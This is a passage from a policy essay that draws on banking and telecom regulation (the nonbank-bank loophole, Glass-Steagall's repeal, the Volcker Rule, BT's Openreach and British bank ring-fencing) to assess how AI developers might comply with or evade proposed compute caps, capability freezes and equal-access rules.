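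Others kept making business loans but changed the terms of their deposits. They offered accounts that let customers write cheques, but reserved the right to require notice before a withdrawal. They almost never used this right, but it meant customers had no legal right to withdraw on demand.

In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close both gaps by changing its regulations. It redefined demand deposits to include any that a bank paid on demand "as a matter of practice", and widened its definition of commercial loans. Dimension Financial Corporation, which had applied to open 31 nonbank banks in 25 states, was among the companies that challenged the change. But another federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, favoured nonbank banks and had given preliminary approval to hundreds of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

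The Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Reserve in January 1986, without dissent. It accepted that the new accounts served the same purpose as ordinary cheque accounts and that there were good reasons to regulate them. But Congress had written "legal right", and the Board's expertise did not allow it to read those words as meaning a usual practice. The Court said the Board had "no power to correct flaws that it perceives in the statute".

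In 1987 Congress broadened the definition of a bank to include any institution that had federal deposit insurance, as well as any that both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. A company could no longer avoid the definition by dropping one of those activities unless it also gave up the insurance that made its deposits cheap. Companies that already controlled nonbank banks on 5 March 1987 could keep them, within limits on their growth and activities.

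The 1987 law also exempted industrial loan companies, small lenders that had begun by serving factory workers. Together they had only $4.2 billion in assets. General Motors acquired one the next year. States that chartered these companies gradually gave them more powers, and before the 2008 crisis their owners included Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. Omarova and Tahyar regard them as in many respects a new version of the nonbank bank.

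### Were the banks' securities worse?

Supporters of the 1933 Act feared that banks would deceive investors. A bank might learn that a borrower was in trouble, sell the borrower's bonds to the public through its affiliate, and have the borrower use the money to repay the bank's loan. If banks did this often, the securities they underwrote should have performed worse than others.

Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this on securities issued between 1921 and 1929. Banks might have done well by choosing safer companies, so the study compared their issues with similar ones from independent investment banks. The banks' affiliates underwrote higher-quality securities, and these performed better than the comparable issues. They conclude that investors knew about the conflict of interest and allowed for it, so banks had to offer good securities to win them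 over.

The economist Manju Puri found that investors paid more for securities underwritten by banks than for those underwritten by other firms. This suggests that investors valued a bank's knowledge of its borrowers more than they feared being deceived. Puri also found that securities underwritten by banks defaulted less often, and Ang and Richardson found the same for bonds from 1926 to 1934.

Separation may still have had value. A later study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995), found that banks got better prices for the securities they underwrote when they kept their underwriting separate from their lending. This supports regulators' interest in keeping the two apart, but it also suggests that banks had a commercial reason to do so without being told to.

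The studies of prices and defaults test only whether banks cheated investors. Banks could sell good securities and still lose depositors' money when markets fell. George Benston reviewed the evidence in 1990 and found no evidence that securities business had caused the bank failures of the 1930s. Kwan compared the 1990s returns of banks and their securities affiliates in 23 banking groups. The affiliates were no more profitable, and their returns varied much more. But their returns were almost unrelated to those of the banks, so a moderate amount of securities business could make the group safer, while too much would make it riskier.

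This research affected how the law worked before Congress repealed it. The Federal Reserve cited Kroszner and Rajan, Ang and Richardson, and Benston in the order that raised the revenue limit to 25 percent, noting that the premise of the 1933 Act might have been wrong.

### Repeal and the crisis of 2008

Less than ten years after the repeal, the United States had its worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Both main parties called for bringing back Glass-Steagall in their 2016 platforms. Economists and officials still disagree about whether the repeal was to blame for the crisis.

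Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the agency that insures deposits, argued that the 1999 repeal let the risk-taking culture of securities firms replace the caution of commercial banks. A European Central Bank study, as described by the Congressional Research Service, gives his view some support. It found that securities issued by large groups containing both commercial banks and securities firms defaulted at a significantly higher rate than those issued by independent securities firms. The study found no sign of the self-dealing that worried Congress in 1933. It suggested that the groups had relaxed their standards to win business in a market that was new to them.

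The main counterargument is that the central events of the crisis did not depend on the repeal. Banks lost heavily on home loans, which Glass-Steagall had always allowed them to make and keep. Lenders that were not banks made many of the worst loans and sold them to investment banks, which the Act had never prevented. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the investment banks that collapsed in the crisis, had not merged with large commercial banks. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, added that Glass-Steagall would have stopped the commercial bank JPMorgan from rescuing Bear Stearns. McDonald (2016), writing for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, also rejects the claim that the repeal caused the crisis.

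A third explanation is the erosion of Section 21, which Congress never repealed. It stopped securities firms from taking deposits, but from the 1970s they increasingly funded themselves with very short-term borrowing that worked much like deposits. Lenders could withdraw this money almost as fast as depositors could, and the government did not insure it. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond review of a book by the legal scholar Arthur Wilmarth suggests that this borrowing mattered more in 2008 than banks' return to the securities business.

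The repeal therefore looks more like an aggravating factor in the crisis than its main cause. Its effect is also hard to isolate, since the limit had already reached 25 percent. The Act's earlier success is just as hard to measure. Bank runs became rare after 1933, but the same law created federal deposit insurance, which gave depositors much less reason to run. In 2010, Congress responded to the crisis with the Volcker Rule, a narrower ban on banks trading for their own profit, rather than restoring the old separation.

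### Thresholds and definitions in an AI law

A compute cap is a ratio, like the Federal Reserve's revenue test, and a developer could get around it in the same way, by enlarging the total. If the cap is 15 percent, a company with 100,000 chips may use 15,000 of them for capabilities research. If it then buys a cloud business with another 100,000 chips, all serving customers, it may use 30,000. A limit on the absolute amount of computing power used for research would prevent this, as would a rule that left acquired chips out of the total.

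The effect of such a limit would also change over time. When fees rose, the revenue test became stricter for banks that had not changed what they did, and they complained. A compute cap would probably become looser, because better AI researchers would get more out of each hour of chip time. Developers would have no reason to complain, so the regulator would have to notice the change itself.

Developers could get around a capability freeze the way nonbank banks got around banking law, by giving up something unimportant. If the regulator measured capability with an average over many subjects, a developer could build a model that was excellent at programming and AI research but poor at law and medicine. The model's average could stay below the limit while it did the work the freeze was meant to stop. A limit based only on skills that matter for AI research would be harder to evade.

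Definitions of which companies a law covers have the same weakness when they join two conditions with "and". California's SB 53 places its main duties only on developers that have high revenue and also train very large models. A laboratory funded by investors, with almost no revenue, could train such a model without taking on those duties. The Sanders and Casar bill joins its six forbidden characteristics with "or". This makes it much harder to escape, but it also means the bill covers models already in use.

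Vague and precise wording can both weaken a restriction. The banks gained when the Federal Reserve loosened its reading of the vague phrase "engaged principally", and their new competitors gained when the law's clear definition of a bank kept the Federal Reserve from tightening it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American courts have been less willing to accept a regulator's reading of a vague law, so an AI agency could not count on the freedom the Federal Reserve had in 1987. It would need explicit powers to adjust the rule. Amodei's proposal includes one such power, to lengthen the waiting period. If Congress gave the agency no power to shorten it, developers would have to persuade Congress itself to loosen the rule.

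## The Volcker Rule: a ban that depends on purpose

The Volcker Rule, part of the financial reform law that Congress passed in July 2010, bans banks from proprietary trading, which is trading for their own short-term profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Whether a bank may buy a particular bond can therefore depend on why it is buying it, whereas Glass-Steagall barred banks from underwriting whole types of securities. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed the rule because the government insures banks' deposits and lends to banks in a crisis, so taxpayers could end up paying for failed bets.

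The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on proprietary trading and certain relationships with hedge funds* (2011), covers positions that a bank takes "principally for the purpose of selling in the near term" or otherwise to profit from short-term price movements. It applies to every company in a group that owns an insured bank, so a bank cannot escape the ban by moving its traders to an affiliate. Banks may still trade US government bonds freely. Two other exemptions depend on the purpose of the trade:

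- Market-making means standing ready to buy and sell securities so that customers can trade when they want to. A bank may build up a stock for this purpose if it aims to hold no more than customers are likely to want soon.
- Hedging means taking one position to offset the risk of another. A bank may do this to reduce specific risks that it already has.

As much as $44 billion of annual revenue at Wall Street's five largest firms depended on how regulators defined the exemption for market-making, according to Treasury & Risk's *Volcker Rule Finalized* (2013).

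### One purchase, four purposes

Suppose a bank buys bonds with a face value of $10 million on Monday, at 98 percent of that value, and sells them on Thursday at 99 percent, making $100,000. Under the Volcker Rule, whether the trade was legal depends on why the bank bought the bonds.

| Why the bank bought the bonds | Status under the rule |
|---|---|
| A pension fund wanted to sell, and the bank expected other customers to buy within days | Legal market-making |
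| The bank had promised a customer a payment that would rise with the price of these bonds, and needed to cover itself | Legal hedging |
| The bank planned to keep the bonds for years, but unexpectedly needed cash | Legal, because it did not buy in order to resell soon |
| The bank's traders expected the price to rise that week | Illegal proprietary trading |

An examiner who saw only the dates, prices and amounts could not tell these cases apart. Proposals that exempt safety work from limits on AI research face the same difficulty, because a developer could run the same experiment to study a dangerous tendency or to make its next model more capable.

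A bank can also have two purposes at once. A dealer who expects a bond's price to rise will buy more readily from customers who want to sell. If customers will probably want $6 million of the bond this week and the dealer buys $10 million, the other $4 million may be a bet on the price, but the dealer can say it expected more demand. Because the statute uses the word "principally", someone has to decide which purpose mattered more. The FCC's 1971 rules on computer services were hard to apply because they required the same kind of judgement.

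### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on positions that it had described as hedges. Its chief investment office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, ran a London portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. The bank said the portfolio protected it against losses on loans and other assets in a recession. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that traders elsewhere nicknamed him the London Whale.

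A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The office had also added large positions that would lose money if companies' finances worsened, which is when a hedge against recession should make money. The subcommittee found that the bank had not documented which assets the portfolio was supposed to hedge.

The Volcker Rule could not have stopped these trades, because regulators had not yet written the detailed regulations and banks did not have to comply fully until 21 July 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *The Volcker Rule*). Even if the statute had been in full effect, JPMorgan could have argued that one portfolio hedged the combined risk of all its lending, because the exemption lets a bank hedge "individual or aggregated positions".

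The regulations that five agencies completed in December 2013 made this argument harder to make. They required a bank to analyse the correlation between a hedge and the position it protected, and to keep showing that the hedge reduced a risk the bank had identified. JPMorgan would have struggled to show that for a portfolio whose purpose it had not documented.

### How regulators inferred purpose

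The 2013 regulations set three tests for whether the ban covered a trade. The first was the bank's purpose in making the trade. The second covered positions that the bank already classed as trading for its capital requirements, which set how much shareholders' money it must have available to absorb losses. The third covered trades that the bank made as a registered securities dealer. A trade that met any of the three tests was illegal unless it was exempt.

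Regulators judged a bank's purpose partly by how long it held a position. If the bank held the position for fewer than 60 days, or transferred most of the risk within that time, they presumed it had bought for short-term gain. The bank could try to prove otherwise. In the example, the bank that unexpectedly needed cash would have to show that it had meant to keep the bonds for years.

Banks found this hard to do, even when the explanation was innocent. McWilliams (2019), then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, gave the example in *Final Rule* of trades that correct a mistake. If a clerk buys the wrong bond on Monday and sells it on Tuesday, the short holding period makes the sale look like speculation. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), which favoured loosening the rule, wrote that regulators never had enough staff to discuss such explanations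 with banks, so banks could not rebut the presumption in practice. Holding a position for longer than 60 days did not guarantee that it was legal, either.

Banks with large trading operations also had to report measurements for each trading desk, including how long it held its securities, how much of its trading was with customers, and where its profits came from. A market-maker should earn most of its money by selling at slightly higher prices than it pays. In the bond example, the reports could help show whether the $100,000 came from that margin or from a rise in the whole market. But an honest market-maker also gains when prices rise, because it has to keep some securities on hand. The measurements could therefore reveal a suspicious pattern over many trades, but not establish the purpose of any one trade.

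The largest banks had to have a compliance programme with written policies, internal controls, training and independent testing. Regulators also restricted how banks paid staff who made hedges, since a trader whose bonus comes from a hedge's profits has a reason to turn the hedge into a bet. Pay is useful evidence of purpose because the bank decides it before anyone trades.

Finally, the chief executive had to attest every year that the bank had processes "reasonably designed to achieve compliance", according to the wording reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart D*. This is weaker than the statement Gandel (2013) described in *The Volcker Rule's not so fatal flaw*, that the firm was not secretly trading for itself. A chief executive could truthfully sign the attestation while a trader was breaking the rule, though signing it gives them a strong reason to check that the processes exist. Gandel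 also reported complaints that banks would do most of the surveillance themselves.

### A fine for poor controls

The Federal Reserve issued its first penalty under the rule in April 2017, fining Deutsche Bank $19.7 million. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FRB issues first Volcker Rule enforcement order and civil penalty* (2017), the Fed found significant gaps in the bank's policies, management and internal controls. South China Morning Post's *US Fed fines Deutsche Bank nearly US$157 million for breaking rule* reports that the bank had admitted to the Fed in March 2016 that its systems for monitoring trades were still inadequate.

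The Federal Reserve fined the bank for failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme, so it did not have to prove why anyone had made a particular trade. A missing control is much easier to prove than a forbidden purpose or the wilful violation that prosecutors had to prove against NYNEX. But this approach can miss a bank that speculates while keeping excellent records, and it can punish one for poor records even if it never speculated.

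The fine was also small. On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2017) fined Deutsche Bank about seven times as much, $136.9 million, for poor oversight of its currency traders. The bank had raised $8.5 billion from investors that month.

### What regulators loosened

Regulators found proprietary trading hard to define, although Volcker had said that "you know it when you see it". Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, complained that every trade would need "a lawyer and a psychiatrist". Within three years of adopting the regulations, regulators had published 21 sets of answers to frequently asked questions.

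Congress made the first large change in 2018. It exempted banks with no more than $10 billion in assets if their trading assets and liabilities were no more than 5 percent of total assets. In 2019 the five agencies rewrote much of the regulation on trading. *Finalized Changes to Volcker Rule* (Meyerson, Noreika and colleagues, 2019) and Gibson Dunn describe the main changes, which took effect in January 2020.

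| | 2013 regulations | 2019 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for banks under the market-risk capital rules | Purpose, capital classification and dealer status | Capital classification and dealer status only |
| 60-day presumption | A position held for less than 60 days is presumed to be short-term trading | A position held for 60 days or more is presumed not to be, for banks still under the purpose test |
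| Market-making | The bank must show by analysis that it expects enough customer demand | Trading within suitable limits set by the bank is presumed legal |
| Hedging | The bank must analyse correlation and show that the hedge reduces risk | The bank must design the hedge to reduce specific risks |
| Chief executive's attestation | Banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Banks with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities |

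McWilliams argued that the old rules burdened banks that did little trading. Banks in the new top tier, which faced the strictest requirements, held about 93 percent of the trading assets and liabilities in the American banking system. Regulators could therefore check the other banks less and still cover most of the trading.

The rule still depends partly on purpose, even though the largest traders no longer face a separate purpose test. Under the capital rules, classification also depends on whether a bank means to resell a position soon, and McWilliams noted that their definition "largely parallels" the one in the Volcker statute. The bank now answers that question when it classifies a position for its capital requirements. This avoids a second inquiry into the same trade but makes the ban depend more on the bank's own classification.

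The change for market-makers shifted the burden of proof. If a dealer expects customers to want $6 million of a bond but sets its own limit at $10 million, regulators now have to show that the limit is too high. They can review limits at any time but do not have to approve them in advance. They had proposed that banks promptly report whenever a desk exceeded or raised a limit, but the final rule only required banks to keep records and provide them on request. Federal Reserve Board member Brainard (2019), in *Statement on Final Rule to Modify the Volcker Rule*, opposed the revision partly because she thought it relied too much on banks to police themselves.

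Regulators disagreed about how much trading the revision legalised. The agencies expected the set of forbidden trades to remain "generally the same", according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to simplify Volcker rule* (2019). FDIC board member Gruenberg calculated in his dissent, *The Volcker Rule* (2019), that the value of financial instruments subject to the ban would fall from more than $2.4 trillion to about $1.8 trillion across banking groups. Within the insured banks, it would fall by 46 percent, from nearly $1.2 trillion to $635 billion.

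Gruenberg counted every instrument that the ban could reach, including bonds that banks might keep for years and could legally hold under either version, whereas the agencies predicted how many trades the rule would forbid. His figures therefore overstate the immediate change, but they show how a bank could get around the ban, by making short-term trades in the categories that the revision had left out. Most of those instruments were held by the insured banks that the rule was meant to protect. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Amendments to the Volcker Rule* reports that Volcker himself wrote to the Federal Reserve's chairman that the revision "amplifies risk in the financial system".

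In 2020 the agencies loosened the restrictions on investing in funds. The statute generally bars a bank from owning more than 3 percent of a hedge fund or private equity fund that it set up, after the fund's first year. *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard* (2020) warned that the agencies' proposal would let banks invest without limit in venture capital funds, which back young companies, and in funds that make loans. The final version was broadly similar to the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial regulators modify Volcker rule* (2020).

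Regulators have continued to adjust these boundaries. Newsroom America reports that on 2 December 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirmed that they may buy non-controlling stakes in venture capital funds and withdrew its 2021 guidance on the subject. In March of that year, the OCC and two other agencies proposed changes to the capital rules for banks with significant trading, described in OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). For the largest traders, the Volcker ban has depended on those capital rules since 2019, so changing which positions the rules class as trading could also change what the ban covers.

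### Bond dealing under stress

Critics of the rule worried that banks would stop buying bonds from customers whenever the purchase might look like speculation. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou tested this in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress* (2018) by studying what happened after rating agencies downgraded a company's bonds. A downgrade makes many investors want to sell at once, so they need a dealer willing to hold the bonds until new buyers appear. That may take a long time, and the dealer's holdings can start to look like a bet that the price will recover.

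The study found that downgraded bonds became harder to trade after the rule. Dealers covered by the rule reduced their market-making, and other dealers did not make up the difference. New capital requirements and stress tests introduced around the same time could have caused the same retreat, but covered dealers not constrained by them also changed their behaviour, which points to the Volcker Rule.

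An earlier version from 2016, *The Volcker Rule and Market-Making in Times of Stress*, found that dealers not covered by the rule provided some additional help, but too little to prevent the overall decline. It also found, in a passage that Gibson Dunn quotes, that the relative worsening of trading conditions after a downgrade was as large as during the financial crisis. This compares downgraded bonds with other bonds in the same period, so it does not mean that the whole bond market was in as much trouble as in 2008.

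The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform objected to using this research as a case for repeal. Its *AFR Response to Federal Reserve Discussion Paper* (2017) called it "simply false" to present the research as showing that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The objection is sound, because the study measured a cost to investors but not how much safer the banks became. Some of that cost may even result from the added safety, since a bank that declines to buy a falling bond avoids a loss if the price keeps falling.

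### Closed desks and total risk

The best argument for the rule is that banks stopped open proprietary trading, in several cases years before they had to. Goldman Sachs began to close its Principal Strategies group, which traded with the firm's own money, in 2010, and some of the team moved to the investment firm KKR. Morgan Stanley turned its Process-Driven Trading group into an independent company, and Citigroup closed its proprietary desk in early 2012. Although the purpose of an individual trade can be uncertain, these desks had no customers and their stated job was to speculate, so the banks could not plausibly have described their work as market-making. The traders who left could still speculate elsewhere, which was acceptable because their new employers did not have insured deposits.

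Banks' trading results also support the defence. Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021), in *Banks as Regulated Traders*, used confidential regulatory data to estimate how weekly trading profits responded to movements in shares, interest rates, credit, currencies and commodities. If a desk's profits rise and fall with the stock market, it is carrying stock market risk, however its managers label the trades. American banks had large exposures to the stock market before the rule and cut them afterwards, but they still had exposures to credit and currencies. This method doesn't require judging the purpose of each trade, but it cannot show whether the remaining exposures came from bets or from serving customers.

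Less trading did not necessarily make the banks safer overall. In *Full compliance*, Keppo and Korte used ten years of quarterly data on all American bank holding companies to compare those the rule affected with the rest. The published study, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, found that the affected banks reduced their trading books relative to their total assets by 2.34 percent more than other banks did, but their overall risk did not fall. They made their other assets riskier, and there was some evidence that they took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged their banking business less.

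The study's explanation is that each bank has a target for total risk. Suppose a bank closes a trading desk and replaces the lost income by lending to weaker companies. It has obeyed the ban, but its depositors may be no safer.

These findings are compatible with those of Falato and colleagues, who measured trading risk, whereas Keppo and Korte measured risk across the whole bank. Keppo and Korte also studied how banks responded to the rule's announcement, before they had to comply fully, so their results do not show what happened after examiners began enforcing it. There is good evidence that the ban reduced the activity it prohibited, but weaker evidence that it reduced the risk it was meant to address.

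The economist Darrell Duffie argued in 2012, in a passage quoted in Money and Banking's *The Costs of Inefficient Regulation*, that capital and liquidity requirements would control the dangers of market-making at lower cost. A regulator would compare a bank's possible losses with the money it has available, and would not need to know why the bank bought a bond. The London Whale's portfolio would have required more capital as it grew, whether or not it was a hedge. This approach avoids the problem of intent but gives up part of what Volcker wanted, since a bank with enough capital could keep speculating while holding insured deposits. It also needs a reliable measure of risk, and in January 2012 JPMorgan changed its risk model for the London portfolio, which roughly halved the reported risk just before the largest losses.

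## Walls inside one company: BT's Openreach and Britain's ring-fenced banks

Under the Volcker Rule, whether a trade is legal depends on why the bank made it. Two British rules avoid judging motives by letting a company keep two activities but putting a wall between the units that do them. BT has run its local telephone lines behind such a wall since 2006, and Britain's largest banks have kept household deposits behind one since 2019. Most of the proposed AI rules would likewise leave the newest model and the research on its successor under one owner.

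### Same product, same terms, same system

BT owned most of the lines into British homes. It sold telephone and broadband service over them and also rented them to competitors. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, believed this gave BT the ability and the incentive to discriminate against those competitors, according to Furmston (2026), of the Equality of Access Office. Ofcom could have referred BT for a competition investigation that might have ended in a breakup. Instead, BT voluntarily offered legally binding undertakings, which Ofcom accepted in September 2005.

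The main promise was "equivalence of inputs". For most of the products that rivals depended on, BT had to supply them with exactly what it supplied to its own retail units. Openreach, the new division that ran the lines, describes this in *Equivalence* as the same prices, processes and timescales for everyone. It could sell a faster service at a higher price, but only if every customer could buy it.

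Giving rivals the same ordering process as BT's retail staff matters as much as giving them the same price. Suppose rivals order lines through a separate computer system. If it keeps breaking down, only the rivals lose customers, and the regulator has to prove that BT neglected it. If everyone uses the same system, BT also loses sales when it breaks down, so BT has a reason to fix it. The American rules of 1986 required telephone companies to offer competitors only comparable connections, which left room for disputes about what was comparable.

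Ofcom also wanted BT to reorganise. Openreach had its own management, accounts and systems, and its staff could not tell BT's retail units about a rival's confidential plans, such as a large order for lines in one town. An Equality of Access Board with a majority of independent members monitored all this.

### The fine and the legal split

Equal treatment does not guarantee good treatment. In March 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had paid telecoms companies too little compensation for installing high-speed business lines late. Openreach could extend a deadline by assuming the customer's consent if something outside its control caused the delay, but it misused this power between 2013 and 2014. BT also expected to pay the affected companies about £300 million.

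BT's own retail units also bought lines from Openreach. If Openreach underpaid them, the money stayed within the group, but an outside company that was underpaid lost money. Prices raise the same problem, because a high charge for a line is a cost to a rival but only an internal transfer for BT. Ofcom therefore had to control many of Openreach's prices as well as requiring it to charge BT and its rivals the same.

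By then Ofcom had also decided that the wall was too weak, mainly because BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions. In July 2016 BT offered to strengthen the arrangement. Ofcom (2017) found that offer insufficient, partly because Openreach was a division of BT, but accepted a later one that made Openreach a legally separate company. FiberCop, the Italian network operator, describes the new Openreach as a distinct company within the BT group, with its own staff and a dedicated unit at Ofcom monitoring it. In October 2018 Ofcom released BT from the 2005 undertakings (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom releases BT from 2005 Openreach undertakings*). The commitments that replaced them still require equal treatment of customers (BT, 2018).

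BT still owns Openreach and receives its profits, so it still has a reason to favour itself. The legal split gave the people who run Openreach more independence to resist such favouritism, but it came almost 12 years after the original undertakings, and an AI regulator would probably have far less time.

### Competition and investment

Competition grew quickly after 2005. Rivals were running their own equipment on about 200,000 of BT's lines at the end of that year, and on more than five million by early 2009. BT's share of retail broadband was later 34 percent, compared with a European average of 40 percent for former monopolies. But BT had cut what it charged for these lines shortly before the undertakings, so the growth in competition was not all due to separation.

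The evidence on investment is less favourable. *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks* (Crandall, Eisenach and Litan, 2010) studied Britain, Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Sweden, which had introduced some form of separation since 2002. It found no evidence that separation had increased broadband take-up or investment, and argued that it could discourage companies from building new networks. A company gains less from building a network if it must share it with rivals on equal terms. Jamison (2013) draws a similar lesson from the United States, where separation lowered efficiency and delayed innovation, and companies used disputes over the rules to gain an advantage over one another.

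Supporters maintained that Ofcom's policies had increased competition without harming investment, according to a report for the Canadian telephone company TELUS that disputed their position. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities* recommends that governments seriously consider stronger forms of separation when they open a market to competition. Supporters could also point out that most of the five countries had only a year or two of experience when Crandall and colleagues studied them, while a national fibre network takes a decade to build.

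A later study with more years of data, Sidak and Vassallo's *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers* (2015), found that prices had fallen, but so had investment and customer satisfaction, and that Britain lagged comparable countries in building new networks. FiberCop's figures show that only 2 percent of British broadband subscriptions used fibre all the way to the building around the time of the legal split. Openreach has since built such connections to more than 20 million premises while still walled off from the rest of BT. Separation therefore did not prevent this investment, though it may have delayed it. Competition from new fibre companies and more favourable price rules probably contributed more to the investment than the legal split did.

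A delay of that kind counts against separation in telephony. In AI research it would be the purpose of the rule.

### What the bank ring-fence separates

The wall inside British banks exists to protect depositors. After the 2008 crisis, an official commission recommended keeping everyday banking apart from investment banking, and Parliament passed a law requiring this in 2013. The law took full effect on 1 January 2019 and applied to banking groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. Five had to restructure: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Santander UK and the Royal Bank of Scotland, now NatWest. *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021) describes where each activity had to go.

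| Where | Activities |
|---|---|
| Only inside the ring-fenced bank | Deposits, payments and overdrafts for individuals and small businesses |
| Only outside it | Trading for the bank's own profit, underwriting securities, most lending to other financial institutions |
| Either side | Mortgages and loans to companies |

The ring-fenced bank needs its own capital and ready cash, and independent directors. It may lend to the rest of its group only on the terms it would offer an unrelated company. Without that condition, a group could collect deposits through the ring-fenced bank and lend them cheaply to its traders.

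Ring-fencing cost the banks about £2.9 billion to set up and costs another £1.5 billion a year to run, according to the Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading (2022), which reviewed the system for the government. The set-up cost was near the top of the range the Treasury originally estimated, and the annual cost was below the estimated range.

The panel found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence. Many were overcautious and withdrew services the law allowed, to avoid breaches and save on paperwork. One small business lost access to a basic savings account because the law classed the business as a financial institution, a category that also included high-street mortgage brokers. American banks, by contrast, had spent years stretching the limits of Glass-Steagall. British supervisors had only five banking groups to watch, which probably helped, and an AI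 regulator would have similarly few developers to watch.

### Where the deposits went

Ring-fencing changed what banks did with their money. Chavaz and Elliott give the example of a bank whose assets are 80 percent mortgages and 20 percent investment banking. It gets 60 percent of its funding from deposits and borrows the rest from investors. Before separation, deposits in effect fund 60 percent of each asset. Afterwards, deposits fund only the mortgages, so they cover 60/80, or 75 percent, of the mortgages and none of the investment banking.

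HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) cites research showing that between 2010 and 2019 deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing from investors. In the example, the cost of funding a mortgage therefore falls by 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.1 points, while the cost of funding the investment bank rises by 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42 points. So the bank has a reason to lend more to home buyers and less to large companies.

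To test whether banks did this, Chavaz and Elliott used the long gap between the law's passage and its start date. A one-year loan made in January 2017 would be repaid before ring-fencing began, but a four-year loan would run for two years afterward. Banks changed the terms of the longer loans more, as expected if ring-fencing mattered. A bank whose mortgages gained 22 percentage points of deposit funding cut its mortgage rates by 0.2 points. Outside the ring fence, a bank that lost 11 points of deposit funding joined 15 percent fewer large shared loans to companies.

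The 2021 paper and its published version, *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026), also report that the big banks took mortgage business from smaller banks, which moved into riskier mortgages that paid more. The rule was meant to make banking safer, but it shifted some risk to banks it did not cover.

The panel considered the fence's effect on the whole mortgage market minor, citing research that attributed to it about 10 percent of the fall in mortgage margins between 2013 and 2019. This is compatible with Chavaz and Elliott's finding, which came from comparing loans and banks that the fence affected to different degrees. The fence can create a clear difference between banks and still account for little of a fall that had many causes.

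Barring an AI developer's newest model from capabilities research would have an effect somewhat like ring-fencing deposits. The developer would have more capacity available for customers, security work and other permitted uses. Smaller companies selling AI products might then face stronger competition from the developers the rule was meant to restrain.

It is less clear whether the fence made the whole system safer. The panel thought it had made large retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise, but credited newer powers, not the fence, with reducing the expectation of government rescues. Those powers let the Bank of England manage a failing bank without taxpayers' money. The investment banks outside the fence also turned out to provide essential services, so the government could not simply let them fail. Mondaq's *UK Ring-Fencing Reform* questions whether ring-fencing targeted the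 right problem, since British banks' losses in 2007 and 2008 came mainly from imprudent lending, and a ring-fenced bank can still make bad loans.

### Loosening the fence

The government has loosened the ring-fencing rules since the panel reported. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion and exempted banks that do little trading. It announced a wider review that July, and in May 2026 it published a plan to keep the ring-fence but relax the limits on what can cross it.

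The main change is a "New Growth Allowance", which would let a ring-fenced bank do otherwise forbidden business worth up to 10 percent of its assets, weighted by their credit risk. The government expects this to unlock up to £80 billion of finance for companies and infrastructure. It also proposes to let ring-fenced banks sell businesses more products that protect against risks such as exchange-rate changes. The banking regulator plans to remove the rules that stop a ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group from sharing services such as computer systems, arguing that newer rules already keep essential services running if part of a group fails.

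Some banks asked the government to let deposits fund the rest of the group on easier terms, because their ring-fenced units held more cash than they could use. The government refused because it decided this would make the ring-fenced unit and the rest of the group financially dependent on each other, which ring-fencing is meant to prevent.

HM Treasury's consultation on the details closed on 8 September 2026, and the final rules are due in 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill. The minister in charge has changed since the review began. John Healey was Chancellor by the autumn Budget, according to Law360's *UK Gov't To Temporarily Raise Bank Surcharge To 6%*.

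The government would measure the allowance as an average over 36 months, so that a brief change in a bank's assets does not put it in breach. A compute cap averaged over the same period would let a developer save up its allowance. Under a 15 percent cap, for example, it could keep capabilities research at 5 percent of its computing power for nine quarters, then raise it to 45 percent for the three quarters when research was moving fastest, without ever breaching the cap.

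### Equal access for AI

Equivalence of inputs suggests a different rule for AI, under which a developer could use a model for capabilities research only if outsiders could use it too. Howard's proposal would bar the leading developer from using its own best model, whereas this rule would let it use that model on the same terms as everyone else. Patel and Brinton have proposed versions based on public release. BT's history suggests that release alone would still leave developers considerable room to favour themselves.

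A developer could release a model with strict filters and give its own researchers an unfiltered copy. It could let outsiders run a hundred copies at once while running 100,000 itself. It could also "release" the model to a single friendly customer. A strict rule would require the developer to give everyone the same version, speed and limits, through the same interface. The developer's researchers would then face the same outages and refusals as its customers and have a reason to get them fixed.

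Requiring equal prices would do less to put outside laboratories on an equal footing with the developer. If a task costs $2 to run and the developer charges $10, an outside laboratory spends $10, while the developer pays the $10 to itself and spends only $2. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because each task the developer runs for itself then displaces a customer who would have paid $10. When chips are plentiful, a regulator would need to control the price, as Ofcom did, or accept that the developer gets its research help at a discount.

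Outsiders could help with enforcement by complaining about poor access to a released model. But, as with a waiting period, they would not notice if the developer secretly used a better one.

### What equal access would slow

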